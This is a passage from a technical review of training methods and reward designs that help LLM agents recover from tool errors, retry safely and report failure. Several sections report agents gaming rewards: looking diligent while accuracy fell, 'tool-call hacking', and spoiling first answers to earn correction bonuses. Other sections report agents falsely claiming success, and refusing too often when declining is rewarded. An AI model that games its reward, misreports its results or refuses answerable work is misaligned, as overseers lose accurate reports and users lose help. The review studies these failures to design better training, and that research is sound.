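PALADIN's training alone improved recovery by 27 to 38 percentage points. But every model did better with only a list of remedies than with only PALADIN's training. For Llama, training on recoveries alone did no better than training on successful runs. The harness can look up remedies, so much of PALADIN's benefit doesn't depend on changing the model.

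GPT-5 also simulated the tools and graded the results, using guidelines that specified the expected recovery. The scores may therefore partly measure how closely an agent's remedies match GPT-5's, which would favour a model trained on GPT-5's examples.

### Fission-GRPO: practising on the agent's own mistakes

Reinforcement learning can penalise a failed call without teaching the model what to do next. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, makes the model attempt each case several times and compares the scores within that group:

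advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the billing service has renamed a field, and the agent uses the old name in all eight attempts. Every attempt scores 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from them.

If one attempt happens to use the new name and scores 1, its advantage is about 2.6, and the other seven get about −0.4. The model learns to use the new name from the start, but it hasn't practised reading an error message and correcting its call. The negative advantage can also discourage sensible reasoning that came before the mistake.

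Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO*, added that practice to the training:

1. The model makes eight attempts at a case, and ordinary GRPO compares each one with a known correct call.
2. For each wrong call, a program or a second model writes an error message of the kind a real tool might return. The second model sees both the wrong call and the correct one, but it has instructions not to reveal the answer.
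3. The training software adds the wrong call and the error message to the conversation. The model makes several new attempts from that point, and GRPO compares those.

The message helps some of the new attempts succeed, so their scores differ more often, and GRPO learns from those differences. The software uses the newest mistakes first, so the model trains on the kinds of errors it currently makes. *SENTINEL* (2026) describes a related approach that creates new training tasks from an agent's failed runs.

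Zhang and colleagues tested the method on multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of tool use. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| GRPO | 42.8% |
| Fission-GRPO with the same generic error message every time | 44.0% |
| Fission-GRPO with specific error messages | 46.8% |

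After an error, the model recovered 5.7 percentage points more often than with GRPO. Extra training doesn't explain the difference, because GRPO with the same total number of updates solved only 41.8% of the tasks. Most of the gain came from the specific messages, some of which may give strong hints. Zhang and colleagues give "parameter status expects value OPEN" as an example of a message that doesn't reveal the answer, but it names the required value.

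In one file-handling task, the untrained model kept repeating invalid commands. The GRPO model guessed where a missing file was and then invented a command option. The Fission-GRPO model searched for the file and used the location it found. This is only one example, but an agent needs this kind of checking when it isn't sure what an earlier action did.

All the training errors were the model's own mistakes, so the right response was always to change the call. That response doesn't suit a 503, where the call was correct and the service was down. In Kraishan's tests, agents that kept calling a tool after a timeout already tended to change the arguments. Fission-GRPO could strengthen this tendency, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test outages separately.

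### ToolRL-DR: training on altered inputs

In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used domain randomisation, a robotics technique in which a robot trains in many variations of a simulation so that real conditions are less likely to be unfamiliar. (The conference ICML lists the paper as *When Simulation Lies*.) They altered the training data from an existing method, ToolRL, in 16 ways, such as adding typos to a user's request, rewording a tool's description, or adding a second tool with the same name and the wrong inputs.

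The model then trained with GRPO, which scored the format of each call and whether it used the right tool and arguments. The training included no timeouts or other runtime errors.

Zhou and colleagues tested recovery by replacing the result of the model's first tool call with an error and scoring the model's next response. A correct call earned full credit. The table shows the share of correct responses on 199 tasks.

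| Injected error | Before reinforcement learning | After training on unaltered data | After training on altered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 54% | 48% | 55% |
| Rate limit (429) | 19% | 7% | 19% |
| Invalid credentials (401) | 20% | 11% | 22% |
| Server error (500) | 40% | 34% | 47% |
| Malformed reply | 54% | 57% | 59% |
| Reply in an unexpected format | 36% | 38% | 45% |
| Average with errors | 37% | 32% | 41% |
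| No error | 61% | 64% | 64% |

Before any reinforcement learning, runtime errors reduced accuracy by 23.7 percentage points. Training on unaltered data widened that gap to 31.5 points, while training on altered data left it at 23.1. Zhou and colleagues say that ToolRL-DR closed about 27% of the gap, but they measure this from the 31.5 points, so most of the improvement came from avoiding the widening. The final model answered correctly after an error about 4 points more often than the original one, but a difference that small could be chance.

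### Did the model learn to persist?

Zhou and colleagues think the improvement came from "a more persistent retry policy". Their breakdown of the failures partly supports this. Across 1,194 tests with errors, the model trained on unaltered data made no usable second call in about 380, compared with about 240 for the ToolRL-DR model. In one test, a bank balance lookup timed out, and the model trained on unaltered data asked the user for the access token again. Retrying would have been better for such a simple lookup.

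However, the test gives the model only one more turn, so it measures whether the model retries once, not how long it persists. In a harder version, the timeout could recur up to three times, and the accuracy of the model trained on unaltered data fell from 47.7% to 14.6%. This version would have been a better test of persistence, but Zhou and colleagues report no result for ToolRL-DR on it.

The test also rewards retries that would be wrong in practice. A model scores zero if it stops after a 401 error and reports invalid credentials, even though PALADIN trains models to respond this way. ToolRL-DR's accuracy rose by 11 points for 401 errors, 12 for rate limits and 7 for timeouts. This looks more like a general tendency to retry than better judgment about when a retry can work. OpenAI's o4-mini answered correctly after 62% of timeouts but only 7% of rate limits and 10% of 401 errors, perhaps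 because it often stopped after those two errors.

A general tendency to retry helps only with temporary faults, which were a small minority in the MCP bug reports that Iannillo and colleagues classified. With other faults, an agent that retries more wastes more turns.

Retrying can do more harm when the call changes something. The benchmark gives full credit for retrying after a timeout even when the tool opens a bank account or adds a calendar entry. Suppose 1,000 charges time out, half of them have already gone through, and the card service doesn't accept idempotency keys. At the rates in the timeout test, ToolRL-DR would resend about 70 more charges than the model trained on unaltered data. About half of these would complete charges that had not gone through, and the rest, about 35, would charge customers twice.

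### Imitation compared with trial

An agent rarely discovers by chance that it should wait 30 seconds or stop after a 401, so it helps to show it an example. Vuddanti and colleagues report that agents trained on injected failures without GPT-5's written recoveries tended to retry once and missed chances to switch tools, but they give no figures for this comparison.

The drawback of imitation is that the examples stay the same while the model's mistakes change, which is Zhang and colleagues' main argument for practising on fresh errors. The model also copies any gaps in the teacher's advice, such as treating a timed-out charge like a timed-out lookup.

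Imitating only successful runs can damage an agent's ability to recover. Zhou and colleagues also tested a 3-billion-parameter model trained by imitation on unaltered ToolRL data. It solved 60% of tasks without errors, but after a runtime error it responded correctly only 2% of the time. A model trained by reinforcement learning on unaltered data did so 32% of the time. The successful examples presumably contained no errors to recover from, so this result isn't evidence against imitating good recoveries. None of the three papers compares imitation with reinforcement learning on the same set of recoveries.

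It might make sense to start with imitation, to introduce behaviours the model rarely tries, and then use reinforcement learning so the model can practise them on its own mistakes. The three studies make this plausible but don't test it.

### New tools, new faults and normal use

Fission-GRPO has the clearest evidence of transfer to new tools. Zhang and colleagues tested it on TAU-Bench, where agents serve simulated customers. The 8-billion-parameter model completed 51.3% of retail tasks with Fission-GRPO, compared with 39.1% with GRPO, and the 4-billion one completed 37.4%, compared with 20.0%. The smallest model hardly improved. On the retail and airline tasks of the newer TAU2-Bench, another variant of GRPO did slightly better than Fission-GRPO with the largest model. These scores count completed tasks, so some of the gains may come from making fewer mistakes rather than from recovering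 better.

The evidence for PALADIN is harder to interpret. Vuddanti and colleagues report that PALADIN kept 95.2% of its recovery performance with unfamiliar tools, but they don't give the underlying scores. For unfamiliar errors, they report recovery rates of 79.8% for Llama and 94.7% for Qwen. Both rates match the main results to one decimal place, so it isn't clear that they come from a separate test.

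ToolRL-DR shows some transfer to new faults, but training on the faults themselves seems to work better. In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues tested models on tools with misleading names or descriptions. Accuracy was 18.8% after training on unaltered data, 23.0% after training on other kinds of alteration, and 30.3% when the training also included misleading tools. Training on real runtime errors might likewise improve recovery more than training on typos and duplicate tool names.

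Neither reinforcement-learning method seems to harm performance when nothing fails. On average, Fission-GRPO raised the share of tasks that the model completed without any error by 1.75 points. ToolRL-DR solved 64.3% of unaltered tasks, compared with 63.8% for its baseline. PALADIN included 20% clean runs in its training to protect normal performance but doesn't report a separate score for it. A model trained on failures in 80% of its examples might start to treat good results as failures, so false alarms would be worth measuring too.

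### Which behaviours did the studies measure?

| Behaviour | PALADIN | Fission-GRPO | ToolRL-DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrying after a transient error | Included in the overall recovery rate | Not measured separately | Yes, for one immediate retry |
| Waiting and limiting retries | Taught but not measured | No | No |
| Stopping at a persistent fault | Taught but not measured separately | No | Scored as a failure |
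| Request repair | Included in the overall recovery rate | Yes | No |
| Reporting failure honestly | Yes | No | No |
| Reusing an idempotency key or reading back | No | No | No |

One of PALADIN's more useful results is a drop in false claims of success. Without training, Gemma falsely claimed success after 71% of failures, compared with 35% when trained without the list of remedies and 17% with full PALADIN. GPT-5 judged these claims too, so the figures have the same weakness as the recovery rates.

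*Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) covers more of the choices an agent faces than earlier work. It used reinforcement learning on tasks that called for a retry, another tool or escalation, but its reward gave no credit for correctly stopping.

For simple timeouts, retries in the harness may make special training unnecessary. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) found that adding retries raised their weakest agent's success rate after timeouts from as low as 30% to 100%. When the data was out of date, the same agent succeeded in only 3 or 4 cases out of 10, whatever remedy they tried. Training could therefore be more valuable for faults that the agent has to notice itself.

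To learn to retry safely, an agent needs to practise with actions that may have taken effect despite an error. ToolRL-DR's training included no runtime errors, and Fission-GRPO's errors all came from incorrect calls. In Chen and colleagues' environment, as in ToolMaze, a call that returns an explicit error never runs, so an agent trained there has no reason to learn to check whether the action took effect before retrying, or to reuse an idempotency key.

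## Should training reward these behaviours directly, or only good outcomes?

When a training environment includes charges that time out but may have gone through, the trainer has to decide how to score each attempt. The trainer can reward only the outcome, also penalise extra calls, time and duplicates, or add rewards for particular steps, such as recovering from an error.

The table scores five attempts by the billing agent under a simple version of each option. "Task success" ignores duplicates, as many benchmarks do. The penalty is 2 for a duplicate charge and 0.01 for an extra call, and the bonus is 0.1 for each error the agent recovers from.

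| What the agent does | Task success | Success minus costs | Success plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charges once, with no fault | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sends a wrong field name, then corrects it | 1 | 0.99 | 1.1 |
| Retries blindly after a timeout and charges twice | 1 | −1.01 | 1.1 |
| Retries after a timeout with the original key | 1 | 0.99 | 1.1 |
| Reports that the mail service is down and the receipt unsent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

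Rewarding only task success gives full marks to a run that makes a double charge. The recovery bonus gives 1.1 for causing an error and fixing it, compared with 1.0 for a clean run, so an agent that makes five mistakes and fixes them all scores 1.5. Subtracting penalties gets the first four rows roughly right, but an honest report still scores no higher than giving up silently.

### Paying only for the result

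*MUA-RL* (2025), a method for training agents that talk to users, gives a reward of 1 if the agent fulfils the task and 0 otherwise. The paper argues that a task can have many good routes, and that rewarding only the outcome leaves the agent free to find them. The agent also gets no reward for well-formatted calls alone.

Rewarding only outcomes can improve recovery from errors. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model this way on a coding task and a grid game. They then compared its next step with the original model's from the same positions. From ordinary positions, the trained model made the better choice 47% of the time in coding and 43% in the game. After the researchers inserted a wrong step, it made the better choice about two-thirds of the time. Continuing from the wrong step,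 it finished 38.5% of the coding tasks, compared with 22.9% for the original model.

So the trained model got better at repairing mistakes and, if anything, slightly worse at avoiding them. Its advantage also shrank or vanished under a tight turn limit. For an agent that sends emails, avoiding mistakes matters more than repairing them, because no later step can unsend an email. Zhu and colleagues reduced the problem by varying the turn limit during training. The errors they inserted were wrong actions rather than tool faults, so the result may not apply when a service is down.

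Other results are less favourable. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) studied models that can crop and zoom images. Training mainly stopped the tool from spoiling answers the models could already reach, and did little to help them correct failures. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) reports that an outcome reward lowered average accuracy on long tasks, where agents tend to stop early and guess.

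The answer depends largely on what counts as a good outcome. In Li's LIMBO tests, hidden retries caused many more duplicates but barely affected task success. Training on task success would favour those retries because they finish the task with little effort. The trainer should therefore compute the outcome from an effect ledger, which records the duplicates.

### Charging for calls and time

A reward based only on outcomes does not penalize unnecessary actions. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of training a small search agent, Verma (2026) describes a run that rewarded only overlap with the correct answer. The agent sent many redundant searches without answering any better, and Verma ended the run at about step 600 after it collapsed.

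A flat penalty for each call can discourage useful calls too. *SAAS* (2026), another method for search agents, penalises searches only when the final answer is fully correct, so an agent that can't yet do the task isn't pushed to stop searching. On questions that need a search, it penalises only the searches beyond the minimum required. The same rule would suit an agent's retries, but not its duplicates. If duplicates went unpenalised whenever the task failed, an agent that had already failed could charge the card repeatedly without any penalty.

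A time penalty discourages waiting. Suppose training gives a reward of 1 for success and 0.3 for an honest report, and subtracts 0.01 for each second. The agent then scores higher by reporting at once than by succeeding after more than 70 seconds. In LIMBO, a late email takes 210 seconds to appear in the sent folder, so an agent trained with these rewards would never wait long enough to see it. The penalty would have to be below about 0.003 per second to make that wait worthwhile.

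### Working through one timed-out charge

Suppose the billing agent has sent a charge and received a timeout. Success pays 1, a duplicate costs 2 and an honest report that the outcome is unknown pays 0.3. Let *p* be the chance that the first charge took effect or still will. A blind retry always gets the customer charged, but with probability *p* it charges them twice, so its average reward is:

1 − 2*p*

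This is more than the 0.3 for reporting only if *p* is below 0.35. *TIAR* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to answering questions. It shows that a reward of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining makes guessing worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 0.5. Here a retry that causes a duplicate also nets −1, but the 0.3 for reporting raises the required chance of a safe retry to 0.65.

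The agent has other choices. The last column uses the three equally weighted hidden states in RetryBench, by Liu and colleagues. The first charge takes effect in two of them, so *p* is two-thirds.

| Action | Average reward | *p* = 0.2 | *p* = 0.35 | *p* = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry without a key | 1 − 2*p* | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.33 |
| Report the doubt | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Declare success without checking | *p* | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
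| The same, if a false claim costs 2 | 3*p* − 2 | −1.4 | −0.95 | 0 |
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Retrying with the original idempotency key avoids the risk of repeating the action, provided the first attempt carried the key and the service enforces it. Without a key, at two-thirds in the table, an agent that declares success receives more than twice the reward of one that reports its doubt. Training that rewards honest reports therefore also needs to penalise false claims of success.

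Reading the list of charges before retrying changes *p*. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the network lost the charge, a 40% chance that it went through and is visible, and a 10% chance that it is still in a queue. A blind retry earns 0 on average. If the agent reads the list first, it finds the charge 40% of the time and can stop with a reward of 1. If the list is blank, the chance of a queued charge is 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or about 17%, so a retry earns 0.67 on average. Reading first therefore earns 0.8 on average, minus the penalty for the extra call. If the chances were 50%, 20% and 30% instead, a blank list would leave a 37.5% chance of a queued charge, and the agent should report rather than retry.

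Even so, with these rewards the agent learns to accept up to a 35% risk of charging someone twice, which few shops would tolerate. The limit is 0.7 divided by the penalty for a duplicate, so lowering it to 1% requires a penalty of 70. A penalty that large causes trouble in GRPO, which divides each score by the standard deviation of its group. With one duplicate among eight attempts, the standard deviation is about 23, and the difference between a success and an honest report shrinks from 0.7 to 0.03. For payments, having the harness block unjustified retries is probably better than continuing to raise the penalty.

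### Paying for named steps

The main argument for rewarding steps is that weak models rarely recover at all. In *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B repaired 0.7% of failed tool calls at the first try. If every case were equally hard, about one in 18 groups of eight attempts would contain a success, and the other 17 would give GRPO no difference in reward to learn from. Real cases vary in difficulty, which makes groups with a success even rarer. After training on reflection and repair, the same model repaired 4.7% at the first try, and its repair rate within five tries rose from 6.8% to 26.4%.

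Partial credit also gives the trainer more to compare. *ToolRL* (2025) gives separate credit for the right tool, the right argument names and the right values. Coarser scoring made it harder for models to raise their reward. *MENTOR* (2025) rewarded valid tool calls, and invalid calls fell to nearly zero, while models trained without that reward kept making them. Both rewards depend on checks that a program can do exactly. Zhu and colleagues found that the quality of the check matters. Step rewards helped under tight turn limits in the grid game, where a program can calculate the best move. On a tool-use benchmark with no such program, methods with finer-grained credit did no better than ordinary GRPO.

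Verma's search agent, which was rewarded directly for how it searched, learned to look diligent while its answers became less accurate. Its reward was the sum of five terms: correctness, use of the retrieved text, and penalties for many calls, repeated searches and malformed calls. The last four applied whether or not the answer was right. By step 1,000 the training reward had reached about 0.50 and the agent's use of retrieved text looked excellent, but its accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%.

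*Proof-of-Use* (2025) calls this kind of gaming "tool-call hacking". Such gaming may spread beyond the original task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites work in which models trained on harmless forms of reward gaming then found new ones, and sometimes behaved badly in unrelated ways.

Verma's remedy was to multiply the other four terms by a gate that depends on correctness. With *c* as the correctness score from 0 to 1:

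reward = *c* + *c* × σ(*c*) × (other terms)

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0.5 at *c* = 0 to 0.73 at *c* = 1. The agent gets nothing for good conduct if its answer is wrong, and 73% of the other terms if its answer is correct. Verma reports that the gaming stopped, and that a version without the gate survived but did worse. These are one person's runs on one small model, and Verma's accuracy figures for the final agent differ (31% in one evaluation and 23% in another). *OpenReward* (2025) supports the general idea, though. Its agents searched too much when the researchers removed a similar gate and too little when they rewarded only the outcome.

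If the mail service is down for good, the task can't succeed, so an agent whose reward is gated on success gets nothing for careful work or an honest report. The gate should instead depend on whether the agent reached the best result available. In Verma's formula, the gate also removes the penalties when the answer is wrong, which is the problem described above of duplicates going unpenalised.

A bonus for each recovery is particularly easy to get wrong. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 agent runs that contained errors. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from only some and 20.6% when they recovered from none. A bonus per recovery would reward partial recoveries, even though runs with them succeeded no more often than runs with no recoveries. This is only a correlation, since harder tasks may lead to more errors.

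Models do sometimes spoil their first attempt to earn a bonus for improving on it. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) trained models to reconsider their answers to questions, with a reward for correcting a flawed first answer. They observed models exploiting this by making the first answer worse, and from then on checked each run for it. The incentive doesn't always have this effect. They also tested an earlier method, SCoRe, whose bonus is ten times the improvement between two attempts. A wrong answer followed by a right one gets a total reward of 11 over both attempts, while two right answers get 2. Yet first answers were more accurate after SCoRe training than before it.

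A safer design rewards only what the model does after an error. In *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025), a model that fails a task writes a reflection and tries again. If the second try succeeds, training rewards only the words of the reflection, so the model gains nothing from having failed. Fission-GRPO has a similar advantage when it compares several attempts that continue from the same failed call. *ReflectPO* (2026) also starts recovery attempts from points inside failed runs and assigns credit to individual actions.

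### A mixed reward: Bench2Robust

Bench2Robust, by Chen and colleagues, uses an outcome reward with partial credit and two penalties, but no bonus for recovering. It places each training episode in one of three scenarios, so the trainer knows which response could work.

| Scenario | What the environment does | Right response | Share in the last phase of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | Leaves the original route open | Repeat the failed call | 30% |
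| Switch | Blocks one of several equivalent routes for the whole episode | Use another tool | 45% |
| Impossible | Blocks every route | Escalate to a person | 25% |

Each call to an unblocked tool also has a 40% chance of a fault. Six kinds of fault return an error and three silently alter the data. An episode contains at most five of these random faults, with no more than two in a row on the same tool. Training started with retry episodes only and added the others in stages.

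The reward for a completed task is:

efficiency × repetition, where efficiency = max(0.3, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, turns − 12))

If the agent doesn't complete the task, it gets:

0.3 × (required actions done ÷ required actions) × repetition

The repetition factor is normally 1 but falls to 0.5 after three identical calls and to 0 after four. An agent that finishes in 20 turns earns 0.84, and one that completes two of three required actions earns 0.2. Without the partial credit, every attempt received the same score on 38% of the training tasks.

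The length penalty is mild. Episodes stop at 25 steps, so if a turn is a step, efficiency never falls below 0.74 and the floor of 0.3 never applies. The repetition penalty may be too strict. If a call fails twice and then succeeds, the agent has made three identical calls and, as the rule is written, loses half its reward even though it retried correctly. Calls return an explicit error 26% of the time, so about 7% should fail this way twice in a row until the limit on faults applies. The penalty also counts only identical calls, whereas the agents in Kraishan's tests usually changed the arguments.

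The penalty prevented repetition only when training also included a KL constraint, which discourages the model from drifting far from its original behaviour. Without the constraint, the repetition rate passed 80% and training collapsed within 25 to 30 rounds. One possible reason is that once every attempt in a group repeats itself, they all score 0 and GRPO has no better attempt to reinforce.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 937 customer-service tasks and tested it on 402 others. They also tested a "recovery memory", a block of text in the prompt that lists how often episodes recovered from each tool's errors, which tools can replace each other, and rules such as retrying once before trying anything else. The model had this memory throughout training, but not in every test.

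| Model | Tasks completed without faults | With faults, standard tools | With faults, extra alternative tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 64.3% | 20.1% | 31.9% |
| Trained | 64.5% | 26.4% | 38.8% |
| Base with recovery memory | 65.3% | 36.9% | 43.6% |
| Trained with recovery memory | 63.9% | 40.8% | 45.5% |

The memory text in the prompt helped far more than training did. With the memory in place, training added 3.9 points with standard tools and 1.9 points with alternative tools, though the second gain is within the noise. The scores with memory are somewhat inflated, because the memory updated its figures after each test episode using the benchmark's verdict, which a deployed agent wouldn't usually have. The gains were smaller when there were fewer faults. When 95% of calls had no faults, the trained model with memory completed 62.2% of tasks, against 53.2% for the base model.

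The two methods helped with different faults. The memory added 18 to 25 points for timeouts, rate limits, server errors and malformed replies. Training then added only 1 to 7 points for those, but 10 to 13 for rejected credentials, changed request formats and wrong values. This suggests that a harness can handle routine errors while training focuses on faults the model has to interpret.

None of this shows which parts of the reward matter. The appendices contain no run without the length penalty, the repetition penalty or the partial credit. The paper includes ordinary GRPO, which did not improve on the base model (23.0% against 23.2%), but that version also lacked the memory, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the memory. Each trained model comes from a single training run. Chen and colleagues warn that training for persistence could lead to excessive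 retries against real services.

### Paying an agent to stop

Chen and colleagues left out a reward for stopping because it might encourage agents to give up early. After they added impossible tasks to the training, the share of episodes in which the agent escalated still rose from 23.7% to 33.3%, but they didn't measure whether those escalations were correct.

Agents seem to need help with stopping. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that they keep querying a source they have judged useless, even when they can see a running count of those judgments. Rewarding only correct answers can make this worse. In *BAPO*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that after such training, a search agent's accuracy rose from 41% to 51%, but its share of "I don't know" answers fell from 18.75% to 3.65%.

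When the same researchers gave a reward of 0.5 for "I don't know" on questions where no attempt in the group was correct, a smaller model learned to give up on hard questions, and its accuracy improved less than without this reward. Their eventual method mostly withholds the reward until accuracy stops improving. After that, it still withholds the reward on questions where the agent's answers vary widely, which suggests that the agent is still exploring.

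Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *KARL* why models fall into this trap. Early in training, many groups of attempts contain only wrong answers and refusals. If refusals score even slightly more than wrong answers, they are the best attempts in those groups, so training reinforces refusing before the model has found any correct answers. *KARL* tested this with Llama 3.1 8B on general-knowledge questions. The third row of the table uses the reward from *TruthRL* (2025).

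| Reward | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| 1 if correct, otherwise 0 | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% |
| 1 if correct, 0 if declined, −1 if wrong | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

KARL rewards declining only when no attempt in the group was correct, and penalises it otherwise. It also begins with a stage that mainly rewards correct answers. The resulting model is much better balanced than the one trained with the fixed reward, but it still answers 13.6 percentage points fewer questions correctly than the model that never declines. The fixed reward did more damage with Qwen2.5 7B, which declined 83% of questions and answered only 11.9% correctly.

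*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) controls how often a model stops by adjusting the size of a fixed reward for stopping. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for not answering reduced wrong answers without badly hurting accuracy, especially in larger models. However, adjusting the size of the reward does not show the agent which tasks are impossible.

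A trainer who injects the faults knows whether the agent had any route left, whereas in question answering KARL has to estimate from a handful of attempts whether the model could have answered. The trainer can therefore reward stopping only in impossible episodes. If a quarter of episodes are impossible and a correct report gets a reward of 0.3, an agent that stops at the first error averages 0.075 per episode. An agent that tries every route before stopping averages the same 0.075 plus its reward from the tasks it completes. Bench2Robust already controls which tasks are impossible, so it could have used such a reward. The blocked tools would have to return the same errors as temporary faults, or the agent might just learn to recognise the wording.

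The mix of training episodes matters as well as the rewards and penalties. Abbasloo and Cheng set equal penalties for abandoning a right answer and for rejecting a valid correction. After training, Qwen3 8B kept a right answer against a wrong challenge 89% of the time, up from 53%, but accepted a valid correction only 53% of the time, down from 84%. In their tests, wrong challenges to right answers were about three times as common as valid corrections. If most faults in training go away on a retry, an agent may likewise learn to keep retrying when it should stop. *AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs each task on which an agent should act with a similar one on which it shouldn't, which makes both kinds of mistake visible.

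### A reward for each behaviour

The table covers the behaviours an operator would leave to the model. It assumes an environment with an effect ledger, late commits and redelivery. In most rows, the reward depends on the outcome and the resources used. A step is rewarded or penalised directly only where a program can check it exactly and the agent can't gain reward by creating extra occasions for it.

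| Behaviour | Reward | Safeguard against gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing time limits for commands | Outcome, minus a small charge for time | Include slow commands that finish as well as ones that hang |
| Moving on when retries have run out | Credit for each order completed, minus a charge for calls after the harness reports a final failure | Don't charge for one call to a tool after it recovers |
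| Doing the most important steps first | Outcome, with each step weighted by its value | Vary the turn limit and don't announce which runs will be short |
| Supplying and reusing a key | Penalty for a write without a key where the tool accepts one, and for a changed key on a retry | Require a different key for each order |
| Checking an uncertain action | Outcome from the ledger, plus a penalty for any unjustified retry, even a lucky one | Judge the retry by the evidence the agent had, not by the hidden state |
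| Request repair | Outcome, with training attempts that start from a failed call | Give no credit for the call that caused the error |
| Cross-checking a result | Outcome, on tasks where a wrong value changes the final state | Include many clean runs and charge for unnecessary checks |
| Choosing and labelling a substitute | Part of the full reward, set by how useful the substitute is | Pay nothing if the label is wrong |
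| Stopping and reporting doubt | 0.3 if no safe route remains and the report is accurate | Pay nothing for stopping when a safe route remains; subtract 2 for a false claim of success |

The penalty for unjustified retries exists because some of them succeed by luck, which makes outcomes alone a noisy training signal. A simulator can apply RetryBench's rule automatically because it has access to the evidence the agent had.

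### An experiment to compare the positions

Nobody in these studies has compared the positions on the same agent and the same faults. A fair test would train one model five ways, with each version after the first building on an earlier one:

1. Task success, ignoring duplicates.
2. Exactly-once success, taken from the ledger.
3. The second reward, minus costs for calls, time and further duplicates.
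4. The third reward, plus the payments and penalties in the table above.
5. The third reward, plus flat bonuses of 0.1 per recovery and 0.3 per stop.

Every version should use the same harness, number of attempts and KL constraint, and the harness's own protection against duplicates should be off. Each version needs several training runs, because with only one, a difference could be due to luck rather than the reward. Detecting a difference of five percentage points around a 50% success rate takes about 1,600 test episodes per version, even if the episodes are independent. The test should use unfamiliar tools and faults, and include clean runs, tight turn limits and matched pairs of possible and impossible tasks. It should also include the untrained model with a recovery memory, since adding one helped more than training in Bench2Robust.

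Besides exactly-once success, the researchers should count false claims of success, solvable tasks the agent abandons, and errors the agent causes itself. If the second version matches the fourth on unfamiliar faults, a good ledger is enough and the extra rewards aren't worth their complexity. If the fourth does better only on the faults it trained on, it has probably learned to carry out recovery behaviours without learning when to use them. If self-inflicted errors rise in the fifth version but not in the third, the bonus is rewarding agents for causing errors.
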